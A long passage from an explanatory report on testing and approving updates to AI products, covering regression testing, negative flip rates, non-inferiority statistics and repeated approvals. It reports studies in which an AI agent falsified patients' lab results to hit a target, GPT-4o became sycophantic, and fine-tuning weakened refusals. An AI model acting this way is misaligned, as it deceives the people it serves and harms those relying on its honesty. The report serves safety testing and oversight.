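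The plan would forbid any change to the override, the thermal switch or the software that runs them. It would also forbid a new type of sensor, new uses such as carrying laundry, and any learning in the home that affects how the vacuum recognises people. The maximum speed would stay at 0.3 metres per second, because a speed above about 0.32 would break the 5-centimetre limit with the sensor and brakes in the earlier stopping-distance example. A maker who wanted a faster vacuum would need a new assessment.

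The fixed pass mark of 10 for the dummies keeps the vacuum acceptable, while the comparison stops the maker from using up the safety margin of a vacuum that was originally much better than required. There is a medical precedent for using both. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. Under the update plan, the new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original and be shown to perform no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

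The maker should run all the tests on the complete update, even if it has changed only one part. A change to recognition could make the vacuum exceed the limit on approaches to the stairs, because a model that has learned to keep further from cables might steer it towards the landing more often.

If an update fails any test, the maker keeps the old version in use, records the result, and changes the model before trying again. The maker may retest the same model only if the test itself was at fault, such as when a dummy fell over. Without this rule, a maker could repeat the test until the model passed by luck. A bad model with a 10% chance of passing each test would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

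### Objections

The objection that plans are too vague to bind anyone has some force. Apple's list of changes for the blood pressure feature includes "retraining" and changes to basic hyper-parameters (the settings that control training), which together could cover almost any new version of the model. The reply is that nobody can describe a retrained model before it exists, so the limits have to come from the tests. That is a good answer if the tests cover every serious hazard and have definite pass marks.

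FDA's reviewers can check this, but outsiders often cannot. According to Eglovitch, Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the public documents for the 43 authorised plans: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans, so at least one was missing for about a dozen. No FDA reviewer would check a vacuum maker's plan, so it should be public, including the pass marks.

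Another objection is that a plan covers only what the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. This limits how useful plans are but does not make them unsafe, because an unforeseen change goes through the ordinary process.

A planned change that brings an unexpected hazard is a more serious problem. Suppose retraining makes the vacuum worse at recognising babies in striped sleepsuits. If none of the test dummies wears stripes, the update would pass every test. The override would still keep the vacuum from falling down the stairs, but there is no equivalent safeguard for the baby. Makers therefore have to monitor products after release, and they need more than accident reports to do it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a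 gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

The last objection is that the maker judges its own compliance. This is largely true even under FDA, which reviews the plan but leaves the maker to run the tests and decide whether the update has passed. The maker should summarise its changes in a later application, but FDA does not intend to review them again. The duty to keep records and the penalties for breaking the plan keep makers honest.

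A vacuum maker would face no such penalties, so somebody else should do at least some of the testing. Sending every update to an outside laboratory would bring back the delays the plan was meant to avoid. Spot checks would be cheaper. If a maker falsified the results of ten updates, and a laboratory repeated the tests on one update in five, chosen at random after release, the laboratory would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of the ten.

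## How is an updated model compared with the old one?

Whoever checks an update, whether the maker or an outside laboratory, should give the old and new versions the same test. Software engineers call this regression testing. They rerun a fixed set of cases after a change to find anything that worked before and now fails. In a washing machine's ordinary software, each case has one right result, such as the door staying locked while there is water in the drum, so any failure means somebody made a mistake. A trained model is harder to judge because every version gets some cases wrong. Testers have to find out which cases the new version gets wrong and whether those errors are more dangerous than the old ones.

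*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of test cases that covers core tasks and past failures. The tests run automatically whenever the language model, its instructions or the documents it draws on change. Testers accept differences in wording and look only for breaches such as new factual errors or weaker refusals.

Testers also need separate results for different groups of users, since the overall result can improve while a minority's gets worse. Suppose a heater takes spoken commands, and people over 75 give a tenth of them. An update could reduce the share of their commands that the heater recognizes from 90% to 81% while raising it from 95.6% to 97.7% for everyone else. The overall share would rise from 95% to 96%, but older users who can't easily get up to reach the switch would have more trouble turning the heater off.

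### A smoke alarm that gets better and worse

Suppose a tester tries a smoke alarm's old and new models on the same 2,000 fires and 8,000 harmless events, such as burnt toast and shower steam. The old model detects 1,960 fires and ignores 7,540 harmless events, so it is right 95% of the time. The new one detects 1,950 fires and ignores 7,650 harmless events, so it is right 96% of the time. The maker could truthfully advertise the updated alarm as more accurate, although it misses 50 fires instead of 40.

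Even the separate totals hide part of the change, because the new model does not simply miss the same 40 fires and ten more. Comparing the two models case by case gives this result:

| | Fires | Harmless events | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 1,940 | 7,360 | 9,300 |
| Old wrong, new right | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Old right, new wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |

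A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}}$$

which is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%, for the whole test and 20 out of 2,000, or 1%, for fires. Some researchers divide by only the cases that the old model got right. That makes little difference for this alarm (2.1% instead of 2%), but it would turn 2% into 5% for a model that was right only 40% of the time, so rates from different studies are not always comparable.

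The 20 fires that the old model detected and the new one misses are worth examining individually. If they have nothing in common, the maker may have been unlucky. But if 16 of them are smouldering sofas, and the test included only 160 smouldering sofas, the update has made the model miss a tenth of the fires in a group where people are often asleep.

The maker could reasonably argue for releasing the update anyway, because it reduces false alarms by about a quarter and so fewer owners may disable it. Suppose 5% would disable the old alarm and only 4% the new one. The share of fires detected across all homes would then rise from 93.1% to 93.6%, even though the new alarm misses more fires when it is on. But the maker would need evidence for those percentages, and owners who never disable their alarms would be less safe than before. It would be better to keep working on the model until it gives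 fewer false alarms without missing more fires.

### Why retraining breaks things that worked

The term "negative flip" comes from work on recognising pictures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same pictures but from different random starting numbers. Each was right on 78.3% of the test pictures, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Many settings of a network fit the training data about equally well, and each leads to different mistakes.

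A maker can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the new model both to give right answers and to imitate the old model, with extra weight on pictures the old model had got right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of all pictures, while the overall error rate hardly changed. Giving those pictures more weight without the imitation reduced the rate only to 5.72%. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced it to 1.70%, but took about 15 times as many parameters, which would be a lot for a battery-powered smoke alarm to run.

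A maker needs to consider the negative flip rate alongside the error rate, because an exact copy of the old model, mistakes included, would have a negative flip rate of zero. For safety functions, the maker should calculate both rates separately for the dangerous cases.

### Language models that changed between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of such changes in a commercial chatbot. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% because the June version called nearly every number composite. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. But the June version was better at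 refusing sensitive questions. Of 100 that it should have refused, it directly answered 5%, compared with 21% for the March version. Since one result got worse and the other improved, a maker who ran only one of these tests would have badly misjudged the update.

After an update, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical licensing exam fell modestly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that the negative flip rate, the share of questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, was between 4.2% and 8.2%. It would be 4.2% if the update fixed no wrong answers, and 8.2% if every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

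Newer models also get worse at some questions while improving on average. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. The model got better at about 11% of the questions and worse at about 10%, counting only changes larger than its normal variation between runs. It got worse at physics and better at law, while the other model, Qwen, did the reverse.

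Repeating test cases matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Cacioli compared a single answer from each version of Llama, 83 of the 329 apparent changes were random variation, and the comparison missed 179 of 425 real changes. Testers should therefore repeat any case that seems to have changed, as well as important cases that seem unchanged.

A maker could do much less testing if it could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of an update to Qwen that changed its answer for the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey. They tried to predict such changes using several signals, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best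 for every task and update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model often lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it recovered from the old one.

Going back to an old model can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Switching from Llama 3 to 3.1 made 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong, while switching back made 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements wrong.

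### Updates that weaken refusals

Several recent studies have found that an update can make a model more willing to help with something dangerous. In an alarm or toy, this is more serious than a minor factual error.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*) gave older and newer models from four families the same 726 prompts, written to provoke harmful answers. People then rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Harmful answers became more common in the newer GPT and Claude models and somewhat less common in the Pixtral and Qwen models. Claude remained the safest family. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Users generally want fewer refusals, but answering more prompts gives a model more opportunities to say something harmful. Different panels rated the older and newer models, so small differences may reflect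 the raters as much as the models.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested models on 40 office tasks with targets that gave them an incentive to break the rules. One task was to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and one model met the target by changing the laboratory results of 25 patients who did not. The newer model broke the rules more often than the old one in four of nine model families and less often in the other five. Only the increases for Grok (from 40.0% to 62.8% of runs) and GPT (from 6.3% to 21.2%) were too large to put down to chance. Other AI models judged the runs, and the tasks were very different from those of a consumer product such as a vacuum cleaner. Still, a maker cannot assume that a supplier's newer model is at least as safe as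 the one it replaces.

A maker can also weaken a model's safety by accident when fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a toy talk like a pirate. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to do so after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems.

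Repeating the same training with a different random start changed the rate of harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points. A change control plan that permits "retraining on data of the same kind" can therefore allow models that differ in safety, so the maker has to test the particular model it intends to release.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical test to the internal activity of each original model. The test could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The information remained in the models but no longer led them to refuse. A tester who checked only whether a model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have passed all 138 models, so tests of a talking product need to examine what it says.

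### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that had passed most of the company's checks, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

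The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI compared the update with the existing version in several ways before release:

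| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was "slightly off", mostly because of its tone and style |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | They did not cover flattery of ordinary users |
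| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |

An OpenAI update had good metrics, but some experienced testers had a bad feeling about it, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped train the model to please people. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in such a trial because of the same flattery that made it unsafe. The automated regression tests could find only the failures that their cases covered. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

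The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from users' feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

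OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is relevant when a maker argues that a small update does not need a new assessment.

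### Tests that last as long as a conversation

OpenAI said in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Testing a model on a single question and answer cannot show whether it gradually gives in to someone who keeps insisting.

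Several 2026 papers found that a model can respond well at first and fail later in the conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that were very safe in the first exchange did not always stay safe when a user kept pursuing a harmful aim. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that even a user who isn't hostile can make a model less likely to stick to a correct answer by repeatedly raising alternative explanations, as a worried patient might. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) drew on real ChatGPT conversations of two to five exchanges in which the first reply was fine and a later one was not.

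Conversation length alone also increases the risk. If each of a toy's replies has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a test of one reply will usually miss the problem, but a conversation of 50 replies has about a 40% chance of including at least one unsafe reply. This assumes the replies are independent, and the research suggests that later ones can be worse.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its comparisons. Ahead of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, it also began simulating extended conversations, with a program playing a difficult user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports test results for an August 2026 update. On the standard self-harm test, which judges only the last reply of a fixed conversation, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%, almost the same as the previous version's 93.7%. In the simulated conversations, where every reply counted, the share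 of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so unacceptable replies became three times as common.

OpenAI released the model, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies and that it would investigate the disagreement with the simulations. The decision is defensible, since OpenAI made the simulations deliberately hard and they do not estimate how often such replies occur in normal use. But a trial with real users might contain too few conversations about self-harm to reveal even a threefold increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI had earlier estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and conversations about self-harm may be similarly rare.

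Long conversations are also harder to compare case by case. Once two models reply differently, a realistic user will respond differently to each, and the test is no longer the same for both. A tester can read a fixed script whatever the toy says, which keeps the comparison fair but soon sounds odd. Or the tester can use a simulated child who reacts to each reply, run many conversations with each version, and compare how often each one crosses a safe limit. It makes sense to do both. The simulated child and any AI judge must stay the same for both versions, because otherwise an update to the judge could look like a change in the toy.

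### Testing the whole product

A product can get worse even if its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming assistant worse. The first reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. The second had a fault that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The third added an instruction to keep answers short.

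The underlying models were unaffected, so tests that sent questions directly to them would have found nothing. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction about length. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. The assistant's idle-session fault had also passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only after an hour's pause. A test of a whole talking toy should therefore include leaving it idle overnight and then resuming the conversation.

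A better model can also make the product worse. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which the testing site rejected. Once the team removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, so the model had become better at programming.

Similar mismatches could be dangerous in a toy. Suppose the toy stops speaking after 15 seconds and a supplier's new model gives longer answers. "You can light the stove, but only if a grown-up is helping you" is acceptable advice for an older child, but if the toy cuts it off after "stove", the child won't hear the condition. Testers can find such faults only by listening to the assembled toy, with its own microphone, filter and time limit.

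### Why test sets wear out

A fixed test set makes comparisons fair, but it becomes less informative each time developers use its results. Training on the test set is the most obvious way to spoil it. If engineers add recordings of the 20 broken fires to the smoke alarm's training data, the next model will probably detect all 20 but may still miss other smouldering sofas.

Developers can also make a test unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose a maker trains 20 candidate models that would each detect 97.5% of fires in the long run, tests them on the same 2,000 fires and picks the best. Each model would detect 1,950 fires on average, but if their errors are independent, the winner will detect about 1,963 by luck. It will look slightly better than the old model, which detected 1,960, although it is no better than the other 19 candidates. Dwork, Feldman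 and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that the problem gets worse when developers use each result to decide what to try next, and proposed a way to run many such tests while limiting what the results reveal about the test data.

Reusing a test sometimes does little damage in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes fresh versions of two famous picture tests that had been heavily reused for years. Models scored lower on the new pictures, but those that had done better on the old test generally still did better on the new one. One reason, as the title suggests, is that the models resemble one another, so their errors are not independent. This is reassuring about rankings, but the drop in scores matters to a maker that needs to know whether its alarm misses more than a certain number of fires.

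*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) covers how to approve successive updates when new test data are expensive. Its methods limit how much the developer learns from each result and control the chance of ever approving an unacceptable change. A laboratory could apply the same principle by telling a maker only whether an update passed, not which fires it missed. The maker would then have less information for fixing the model, so it would also need an open test set of its own.

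Tests can also become too easy to show a difference between versions. OpenAI replaced some of its older safety tests because its models were scoring close to full marks. And a new model may fail in new ways. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts that drew harmful content from one generation also worked on another. A toy maker who retests only the questions that caused trouble last year could therefore see the new model handle nearly all of them and still learn very little about its safety.

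New test cases are useful for a comparison only if they are run on the old model too. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier reports are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its tests and graders change. It reruns its previous models alongside each new one. A maker that rents its model may lose access to the old version, so it should run each new case several times on the current model as soon as it writes the case, and add the answers to its baseline.

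## How much testing shows that an update is no worse?

Across 2,000 test fires in the smoke alarm example, the updated model missed 20 that the old model had detected, and detected 10 that the old model had missed. The updated model may really be worse, or the test may have happened to include fires that suited the old one.

The usual way to decide is to calculate how often luck alone would produce such a result. Only the 30 fires on which the models disagreed count, because the other 1,970 do not favour either model. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 30 tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time. Researchers call this probability the p-value, and by convention call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 5%. The maker could therefore truthfully report "no significant difference" between the models, even though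 the new one missed a quarter more fires.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The 5% convention makes it hard for a scientist who hopes to announce a discovery to claim a difference that does not exist. But a maker who wants to release an update hopes to find no statistically significant difference, and the easiest way to do that is to test very little. If the maker had lit only 200 fires, and the updated product had newly missed 2 and newly detected 1, the observed worsening would still be half a percentage point, but the p-value would be 100%.

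How the tester counts results can also change the conclusion. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend counting only results that go against the new model. They designed their test for language models modified to run more efficiently. With their method, the smoke alarm's p-value is 4.9%, so the update is significantly worse on the same 30 fires. Their method is better at catching a decline, but a worse model can still pass if the sample is small.

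China's medical device regulator uses statistical significance to decide which updates it reviews, according to Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If a maker retrains a model on new data, the change counts as major only if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. The maker can make a minor change without a new submission. On this account, a maker could avoid a review by testing less, and one that tested thoroughly might have to submit even a tiny improvement.

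### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester presumes that the new model is worse than the old one by at least the non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable worsening, until the results show otherwise. The maker therefore gains nothing by testing too little.

The tester fixes the margin, runs both models on the same n fires, and counts the fires newly missed (b) and newly detected (c). The upper bound on the worsening, with 95% confidence, is approximately

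$$U = \frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

which is the observed worsening plus an allowance for luck. The update passes only if U is below the margin.

For the smoke alarm, the observed worsening is 0.5 percentage points and the allowance is 0.45, so the bound is about 0.95 points. If the margin is 0.5 points, the update fails, because the results are compatible with a model that misses nearly one more fire in every hundred.

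An update can fail the test without being worse than the old version. Suppose the old and new models are equally good and disagree on 30 of the 2,000 fires. The new model would pass only if it missed no more of those 30 than the old one did, so it would fail about 43% of the time. The remedy is a bigger test, planned before anyone sees the results.

Choosing the margin means weighing an update's possible harm against its benefits, which can't be done by statistics alone. If the miss rate rose by half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%, five more households in every 1,000 with a fire would get no warning. A large cut in false alarms might justify that, but a friendlier voice would not. With a margin of zero, only a model that was actually better could pass reliably, so the maker would have to be willing to reject updates that leave performance unchanged.

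### How many fires does it take?

Suppose first that the maker tests the two models on separate sets of fires. If the models have the same miss rate p, the number of fires needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the margin. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an equally good model an 80% chance of passing. With a miss rate of 2% and a margin of 0.5 points, the formula gives about 9,700 fires per model, or 19,400 in all. A laboratory that lit 20 fires every working day would need almost four years.

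Halving the margin would quadruple the number of fires needed. The number would also roughly quadruple, to about 41,000 per model, if the new model were truly 0.25 points worse, because only half the margin would be left to allow for chance variation.

Testing both models on the same fires, called pairing, greatly reduces the number of fires needed. In separate tests, one model may get harder fires by chance, and the random variation in both samples adds to the uncertainty of the comparison. In a paired test, chance affects the comparison only through the fires on which the models disagree. The share of such fires therefore replaces the term 2p(1−p) in the formula, which is 3.9% here. At the 1.5% disagreement in the smoke alarm test, the maker needs about 3,700 fires, each used to test both models.

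Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, and the reduction is larger when the models are more similar. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two language models that are each right about half the time but disagree on only 10% of questions. Analyzing their results as if each model had answered a separate set of questions would overstate the variance of the difference in accuracy fivefold and could hide a real decline.

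The smoke alarm's maker can save more by recording the sensor readings from each fire and testing every later model on them. The recordings stop being useful as tests if the alarm gets a different sensor or if engineers train a model on them.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since these lengthen the test but add almost no information. They removed nearly half of a large exam for language models while keeping most of the disagreements. This is sensible for detecting a general decline, but a safety tester should be more careful, because the dropped questions may include a hazard, such as a smouldering sofa, that every earlier model detected but a new one misses.

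Pictures from a security camera are cheap, but paying people to label them correctly is expensive. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the labelling by using the fact that an update cannot raise the error rate by more than the share of cases on which the old and new models disagree. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point. If the models disagree on 0.3% of pictures, the new one can be at most 0.3 points worse, so no labels are needed. If they disagree on more than 1%, people label only a sample of the disagreements. At this tolerance, 56% of the tests on harmless updates needed no labels. Where the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the typical test needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 if people labelled every case in turn.

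The method works poorly on ordinary data from homes if the danger is rare. Two smoke alarms could agree on 99.99% of what happens in a kitchen even if one of them missed every fire. The tester would have to measure disagreement on fires alone, separately for each important kind. Balachandran's guarantee also does not cover open-ended text that a judge has to grade, so the method could not be used to approve a new chatbot for a talking toy.

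### Stopping a test early

A maker that lights 20 fires a day will naturally look at the results every evening. If it stops testing as soon as the update passes, the 5% limit on error no longer holds, because the update has had many chances to pass by luck.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in software that decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. One proposed update would have checked the data every day instead of waiting until day 14. This would have raised the rate at which the software launched useless features to 17%, against a target of 5%.

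Sequential tests allow the tester to check the results repeatedly. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a sequential test that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the new model each time the models disagree. If the new model is right, the stake grows by half, and if the old one is right, it halves. The tester accepts the update if the stake ever reaches 20. If the new model is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks.

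Eight wins in a row would be enough. The smoke alarm's 10 wins and 20 losses would leave about 0.00005 of the original stake.

ZayxShawn tried the betting test on AI agents that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for solving problems such as school maths. When no real improvement was available, agents that kept every change with a higher test score adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those did not help. Agents that used the betting test adopted almost none. But this test accepts an update only when there is enough evidence that it is better, so it would usually reject a security patch that left the alarm's performance unchanged. For such updates the maker needs a sequential test with a margin, which Balachandran's method includes.

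### The rule of three

Comparing two models works only if some failures occur during the test. A robot vacuum might fall down the stairs so rarely that neither version falls during the test. The tester then needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

If the vacuum fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1−p)^n. The tester can rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence once this chance has dropped to 5%:

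$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If an update completes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1−p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1−p) is about −p when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

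The illustrative change control plan for a vacuum required 1,000 faultless runs at the stairs. Those runs alone show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 330. At ten approaches a day, that could still mean a fall every month. A tester would need 300,000 such runs to demonstrate the rate of 1 in 100,000 assumed in the earlier examples. The maker therefore has to rely partly on other evidence, such as the stopping-distance calculation and the known reliability of the parts in the override.

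A vacuum also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 20,000 runs is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. For an 80% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs about 47,000 runs and must decide this before testing starts, because extending a test after a failure also gives the product extra chances.

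The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the chance of failure stays the same, that the test conditions match those in homes, and that somebody notices every failure. None of these assumptions holds in homes. Suppose the vacuum's sensor cannot detect the edge of a dark, glossy floor, and 1 home in 500 has such a floor at the top of its stairs. A tester who makes 1,000 runs in each of 30 homes has a 94% chance of not including any home with such a floor. The tester would then record 30,000 runs without a failure and conclude that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, when it was actually 1 in 500.

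When the danger depends on the home, the sample size is the number of different homes tested, and more runs on the same landing do not increase it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 home in 10,000 has a floor that defeats the sensor, the tester would need about 30,000 randomly chosen homes. Deliberately finding and testing difficult floors is much cheaper, but it can't produce a failure rate for the average home.

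The chance of failure also changes as the sensor gathers dust or the owner buys a thick rug. If the vacuum falls down the stairs, the owner may not report it.

The count normally starts again from zero with a new model. It carries over for failures that do not depend on the model, such as a fault in a separate stair override, provided the new model does not drive faster or otherwise place greater demands on the override.

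### Decline over repeated approvals

Even a sound test of each update does not prevent a gradual decline. Suppose the smoke alarm's miss rate starts at 2% and each of ten updates makes it 0.4 points worse:

| Version | Miss rate | Worse than the last version by | Worse than the original by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Update 2 | 2.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
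| Update 5 | 4.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Update 10 | 6.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

With a margin of 0.5 points, each update is acceptable when compared with the version before it, but the final alarm misses three times as many fires as the original. If the maker compares each update with the original instead, the second update already exceeds the margin.

A large enough test would pass all ten updates if each were compared with the version before it. The test with 3,700 paired fires would pass a model that is 0.4 points worse only about one time in eight. But if the maker proposed such a model every week, one would pass about every two months, and ten would pass in about a year and a half.

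Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether automatically approving software updates would cause the same decline. They simulated a diagnostic model judged on its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An acceptable update had to improve at least one measure and lower neither by more than five percentage points.

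In one simulation, the developer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each proposal looked like a fair trade, but every pair of them left both measures lower. In another, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The simulations gave these results:

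| Approval policy | Final sensitivity when proposals steadily got worse | Average sensitivity when proposals rose and fell |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Not shown | 76.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 78.7% |

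When the proposed updates steadily got worse, comparing each one only with the last version lowered sensitivity by about seven points and specificity by about as much. Comparing only with the original prevented this decline. But when the quality of the proposed updates rose and fell, it was barely better than approving every update, because the model could lose its earlier gains and still pass. For example, a smoke alarm that had improved from missing 2% of fires to missing 1% could pass with an update that made it miss 2.4%.

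The last policy did well in both simulations. It required a new model to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. It also kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps to 0.2 or less. When every proposal was a big improvement, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity, but this one improved more slowly, averaging 75.3% along the way, compared with 77.1% for the policy that checked new models only against the last version.

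The simulations mostly assumed that patients stayed the same over time. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two models was better in a seasonal pattern, the policy with a limit on errors ended at about 63% sensitivity, while the original model would have scored 77%. The policy had approved models that were good only at the time of the test. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies approval rules for populations that change. Feng and colleagues also suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For a smoke alarm, that review could include fires in newer kinds of furniture.

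### One error budget for every update

Even when every update is compared with the same fixed version, a bad one can pass by luck. If a maker proposes 20 updates that are all worse by the full margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

A maker can limit the total risk by dividing one error budget among all future updates. Sun and colleagues give update number r a share of

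$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

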